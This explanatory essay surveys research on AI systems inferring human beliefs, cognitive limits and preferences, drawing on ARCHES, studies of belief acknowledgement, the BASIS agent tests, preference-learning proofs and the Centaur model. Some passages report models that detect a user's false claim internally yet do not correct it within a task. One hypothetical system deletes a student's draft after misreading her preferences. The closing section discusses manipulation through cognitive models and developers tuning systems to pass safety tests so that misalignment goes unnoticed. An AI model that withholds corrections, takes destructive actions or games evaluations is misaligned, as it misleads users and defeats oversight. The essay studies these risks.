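Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford tested 24 models with 13,000 questions about beliefs and facts. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief if it was false than if it was true. When the belief belonged to a third person, such as "Mary", the difference was only 1.6%. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou gives the example of a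 user who believes that humans use only 10% of their brains and asks ChatGPT what fraction she believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth, which does not answer her question.

The small gap for third persons suggests that the models can represent a false belief but answer a different question when the user holds it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found more evidence of this in ten open-weight models. The models acknowledged false beliefs 25% of the time when they checked the facts in their reasoning, and 76% of the time when they didn't. Telling them not to check facts raised the rate from 48% to 81% for phrases like "I believe" and "I think".

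Users often need to be corrected, and a doctor who has forgotten a patient's allergy would want to be. But models may stop correcting people when given a task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine request. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims when they stood alone and 10% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%.

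These figures probably overstate the problem, because the requests discouraged unsolicited comments and the researchers could try up to ten versions of each. However, measurements inside one of the models showed that its internal response to the false claims was just as strong when it failed to correct them as when it did correct them. This suggests that the model detected the errors but carried out the request anyway because that was the task it had been given.

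Most of these tests concern false facts, but as *XYBench* (2026) points out, users are often wrong about which method will solve their problem. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe a programmer who sees an error about a missing package and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing. They judged about 47% of users' instructions in records of real coding sessions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. Agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

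Ruan and colleagues then wrote 390 scenarios in which a request is based on a mistaken belief and had another model score the proposed solutions. The table gives the scores averaged over four subject areas.

| Model | Asked only to help | Also told to infer the user's beliefs and background | The same, after ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
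| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |

The instruction to infer beliefs helped every model. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, since GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26 when told just to reason step by step. The conversation helped more than the instruction. A single request often contains too little evidence to show which mistake led to it, so a system that never looks for more evidence or asks questions will miss many mistakes, even if it reasons well about minds.

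### Knowledge absorbed from text

Critch and Krueger feared that belief inference would have a dangerous side effect. A system that could infer beliefs from language might extract people's accumulated knowledge from the whole internet. By default, that knowledge is not in a form that a powerful AI system can use, which they considered one of the main barriers to prepotence.

Much of this barrier has since fallen because developers trained language models to predict text, and the models absorbed a vast amount of knowledge without anyone first working out how to infer what a particular person believes. In the Stanford tests, newer models classified about 91% of factual statements correctly, whether true or false, but still had trouble with the user's beliefs. Zou likewise says that current systems have knowledge of many facts but lack a consistent model of the person they are talking to.

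The same training may even produce the ability to track beliefs as a by-product. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models in which sensitivity to what characters know increased with model size. If so, ARCHES had the order reversed, and holding back research on belief inference would no longer keep human knowledge out of AI systems.

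Some of the danger remains, because people know things they have never written down. A mechanic may diagnose an engine by its sound but be unable to explain how. Methods like that of Reddy and colleagues, which infer beliefs from actions, could in principle capture such knowledge, although so far they have recovered only a few numbers about a simple game. The other risk ARCHES raises, that belief inference would help a system deceive people, does not depend on where the system got its knowledge.

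## Allowing for limits of attention, memory and planning

In another of the ARCHES examples, Alice runs a law firm and hopes to win CharlieCorp as a client. CharlieCorp sends her a long email, copied to her assistant Bob. It mentions only in the last line that it is looking for a lawyer and assumes she would not be interested. Alice is having a busy week and replies "Thanks for the update." Bob suspects she never reached the last line and asks her to reread the email. She does, and offers CharlieCorp a meeting.

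Bob could not have discovered Alice's false belief just by tracking what people had told her, because the information was in her inbox. He also needed to know roughly how she reads long emails when she is busy. Suppose he is 90% sure that she wants the client, and thinks there is a 30% chance that she skipped the ending. If she skipped it, she would send a bland reply 90% of the time, whether or not she wanted the client. If she read it, she would do so 1% of the time if she wanted the client and 50% of the time if she did not. After seeing her bland reply, Bob should still be 80% sure that she wants the client. If he assumed that she reads everything, he would be only 15% sure. In a quiet week, when the chance that she skipped the ending is 2%, he would be 33% sure.

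People who have their facts right can still be limited in other ways. A smoker who wants to quit may know the risks and still smoke every day. *B* in the behaviour equation must also account for these limits, or they will be mistaken for preferences. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who is effectively unable to judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that does not account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging.

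### Assuming a limit or learning it

A designer can build a known human limit into a system, or let the system learn from data how people plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the danger of building in the wrong limit with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take can infer that she wanted to finish on time. If the system instead assumes that she overvalues immediate pleasures, it may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

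To test the alternative, they trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan routes through a grid. In one version, the network first saw tasks with known goals, the same strategy that Reddy and colleagues used for mistaken beliefs. Across twelve kinds of simulated people, the rewards inferred this way earned 89.5% of the maximum score, compared with 79.7% when assuming noisy rationality and 67.0% when assuming perfect choice.

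But the network only approximated planning, which lowered its performance more than learning the biases raised it. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program scored 98.1% and the network 86.9%. But when the person's choices were noisy, the exact program scored only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues recommend combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about bias.

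Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small bias in the model of a person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if someone chooses the bias to do the most damage. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so a more accurate model helps.

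Biases can even make it easier to infer what people want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who looks only a short way ahead. She starts to overtake if she values speed and otherwise stays in her lane. A perfect planner would drive the same way in both cases, so the short-sighted driver's behaviour reveals more about her preferences. But the system has to know that she is short-sighted. Treating biased people as noisily rational sometimes gave worse results than ignoring their behaviour. Modelling the right kind of bias worked better than assuming noisy rationality, even when the model got the strength of the bias wrong.

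### Temptation, forgetting and finding out

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for both false beliefs and plans that people later abandon. They modelled the abandoned plans with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the person's impatience. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. When the same choice is 30 days away, the values are 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, but she takes the $100 when the day comes.

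Some people foresee this and others don't. Suppose the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" person sets out for the cafe by that route but stops for a doughnut, while a "sophisticated" one takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. The program considers combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type (naive or sophisticated), and updates their probabilities as in the folder example.

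In one test, an invented diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the longer route. A program that did not model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The full program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are close to even, and nobody could check the answer because the diner was not real. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human guesses. In another test, where the judges did not know whether the diner's beliefs were accurate, they explained her detours by false beliefs or simple taste more often than by temptation. The program also ranked those explanations higher.

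Forgetting can be modelled in a similar way. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated users who had to look at an object in one room of a maze and then walk to the matching exit. Each memory of the object had some chance of vanishing at every step. Users with a 40% chance learned to look for longer, those with a 70% chance went back to check, and those who forgot everything immediately guessed. After 100 steps, the program estimated this chance from a user's movements to within about one percentage point.

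An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful where to go. This is close to what Bob does for Alice. But Zhu and colleagues tested no real people, and the program already knew the maze, the aim of the task and how memories fade, so it had only one number to find. The work shows that a system can infer a person's limits when it knows what she wants. Understanding an instruction is the reverse problem, because the system must infer what she wants.

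People may also not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that recommends films to someone who is still exploring. If the system assumes only that her choices become, on average, as good as the best option, it can learn her favourite but not, in general, the rest of her preferences. For example, if she always watches thrillers, she may love them or like everything equally.

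The outlook is better if she keeps choosing noisily while her own sense of what she likes becomes accurate. How often she picks each kind of film then reveals what it is worth to her:

*v*(*a*) − *v*(*a*′) = (1/β) ln(frequency of *a* / frequency of *a*′)

If β = 1 and she watches twice as many thrillers as comedies, a thriller is worth 0.69 more to her than a comedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error in such estimates shrinks towards zero under these conditions. But the system has to know β, because if β = 2, the same viewing record implies a difference of only 0.35. They also note that real people do not fit the noisy model exactly, and they propose two conjectures about predicting her choices but do not prove them.

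### What behaviour cannot settle

All these methods assume something about how people fall short. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Consider two descriptions of a woman who orders coffee every morning:

- She likes coffee and chooses what she likes.
- She hates coffee and chooses what she hates.

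Both descriptions predict every cup she will ever order, so more observation cannot show which is right. In general, if *B* is the way she acts on her preferences *p*, and *B*(*p*) = *b* is the resulting behaviour, reversing both *B* and *p* leaves the behaviour unchanged: (−*B*)(−*p*) = *b*. A system that picks the wrong description will work against her.

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both a person's goals and how she pursues them adds only two minus signs to that program. Some absurd descriptions are among the simplest, such as one in which she wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions. They argue that a realistic description is longer because it has to include the strength of every bias, and even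 why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Asking a person what she values does not solve the problem by itself, because her answer is more behaviour that has to be interpreted. People's reports of their own values also change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A system could use these assumptions too. Shah and colleagues tried the assumption that people are close to rational by training their network on perfect planners before training it on biased ones. The network earned 86.4% of the maximum score with this initial training and 2.6% without it.

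Nobody would build an assistant that took the coffee-hating theory seriously, but the objection matters more where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. One person may see the student's late nights as bad planning and another as devotion to her work, and recording more late nights would not show which of them is right.

### People who act and people who teach

A system may also assume that people behave differently because they know it is learning from them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning encourages this assumption. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens if the system expects teaching from someone who is simply doing the task.

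Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a "literal" person is equally likely to use either, while a "pedagogic" person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees someone on the pavement. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic becomes certain, and that certainty is unjustified if the person was not trying to teach.

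Milli and Dragan prove that this error is never less costly than the opposite one, in any game where person and robot share a payoff *U*. Let *H*₀ and *R*₀ be the literal person and robot, and *H*₁ and *R*₁ the pedagogic ones. Then

*U*(*H*₁, *R*₁) ≥ *U*(*H*₁, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₀) ≥ *U*(*H*₀, *R*₁)

The first inequality holds because *R*₁ is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because *R*₀ is the best response to a literal person. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

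They then used data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost people 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, people were paid only for their own points, while in the other they also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. The robots had to work out from the person's path which of the eight applied.

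As the proof suggests, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot when both were paired with people trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the theory exactly, so the problem was how real people teach. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the people trying to teach better than the literal model did. In a simulation with that mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which explains part of the result but is still higher than the literal robot's accuracy.

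A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers much better than either model alone, yet the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. Milli and Dragan prove that a model which predicts people better can even be worse at inferring what they want. The numbers in their proof fit nine users of the assistant from the folder example:

| What the user wanted deleted | Said "temporary files" | Said "clean up" | Said "everything" |
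|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All unused files | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A correctly assumes that both groups use the vague wording a third of the time, while model B wrongly assumes that people who want everything deleted use it two-thirds of the time. Model A gives the observed wordings four times the probability that model B does. But when a user says "clean up", model A gives even odds that the user wants everything deleted, while model B gives odds of two to one, which matches the table. Model B therefore gives the users' true wishes a higher joint probability, 4/27 compared with 1/8 for model A.

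Both models wrongly start from even odds, although twice as many of these users wanted everything deleted. Model B does better because its mistake about wording happens to cancel this error. With the right starting odds, model A would do better. Developers therefore have to test inference separately from prediction, but the result is no reason to prefer inaccurate models.

### Models trained to predict human choices

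The largest recent attempt to model human cognition is Centaur, a language model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). It was built by adding a small number of new parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. For people outside the training data, Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64% to the choices they made, compared with 57% for specialised cognitive models and 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted choices in experiments it had not been trained on, including a study of logical reasoning.

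Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of thinking. They point out that it can recall too many digits and respond faster than any human (Science, 2025). Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". This criticism matters less for preference learning, which could use any *B* that correctly maps preferences to behaviour, whatever its inner workings.

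In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) make a more relevant criticism. For the four tasks that Centaur predicts best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat those of the specialised models on all four tasks. Even when it was given only the person's earlier choices, it beat them on two. Much of its success may therefore come from patterns in people's answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate them, rather than from understanding what they were trying to do.

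Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur predicts and simulates people's choices, which does not show that it would help an assistant interpret an instruction. Also, in many of these experiments, the participants' aim, such as earning points, is clear from the start. A fair test would give an assistant the same ambiguous requests with and without such a model and compare how often it did what the user wanted.

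### Manipulation and safety tests

Critch and Krueger warn that cognitive models can be used to manipulate people. They note that social media platforms already model their users to build addictive features, and fear that a system with detailed enough models could steer a whole society. The same methods described above could be used to help someone or to manipulate her. A program that infers that she prefers the cafe but gives in to doughnuts could plan her a route that avoids the doughnut shop, or sell the shop an advertisement that appears when she is nearby.

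To tell the two apart, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own preferences very badly. Detecting this requires knowing what people want and how they are irrational. But *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that an algorithm which knows how someone behaves and how she is irrational can deduce what she wants, so a manipulator would have the same information as the detector.

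The explicit models described here are still not nearly detailed enough to be used to steer a society. Keeping them secret would give only limited protection, however, because manipulation does not require an explicit model. A platform that shows people more of whatever holds their attention will exploit their weaknesses even without a description of those weaknesses.

The second warning concerns safety tests that an independent institution could run on a powerful AI system before release, using simulated people. If developers have the same simulations, they can tune the system to pass, and a misaligned system may go unrecognised. Critch and Krueger therefore suggest that the institution keep precise human models to itself.

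Keeping these models secret from developers is already difficult. Liu and Ding could run their own experiments on Centaur, so developers can presumably use it too, and general language models can also simulate users, as in the tests by Pu and colleagues. An institution could still use a public method to train a model on human data it never releases. But developers with millions of users may have better records of human behaviour than any tester, and could build similar models without seeing the secret ones.
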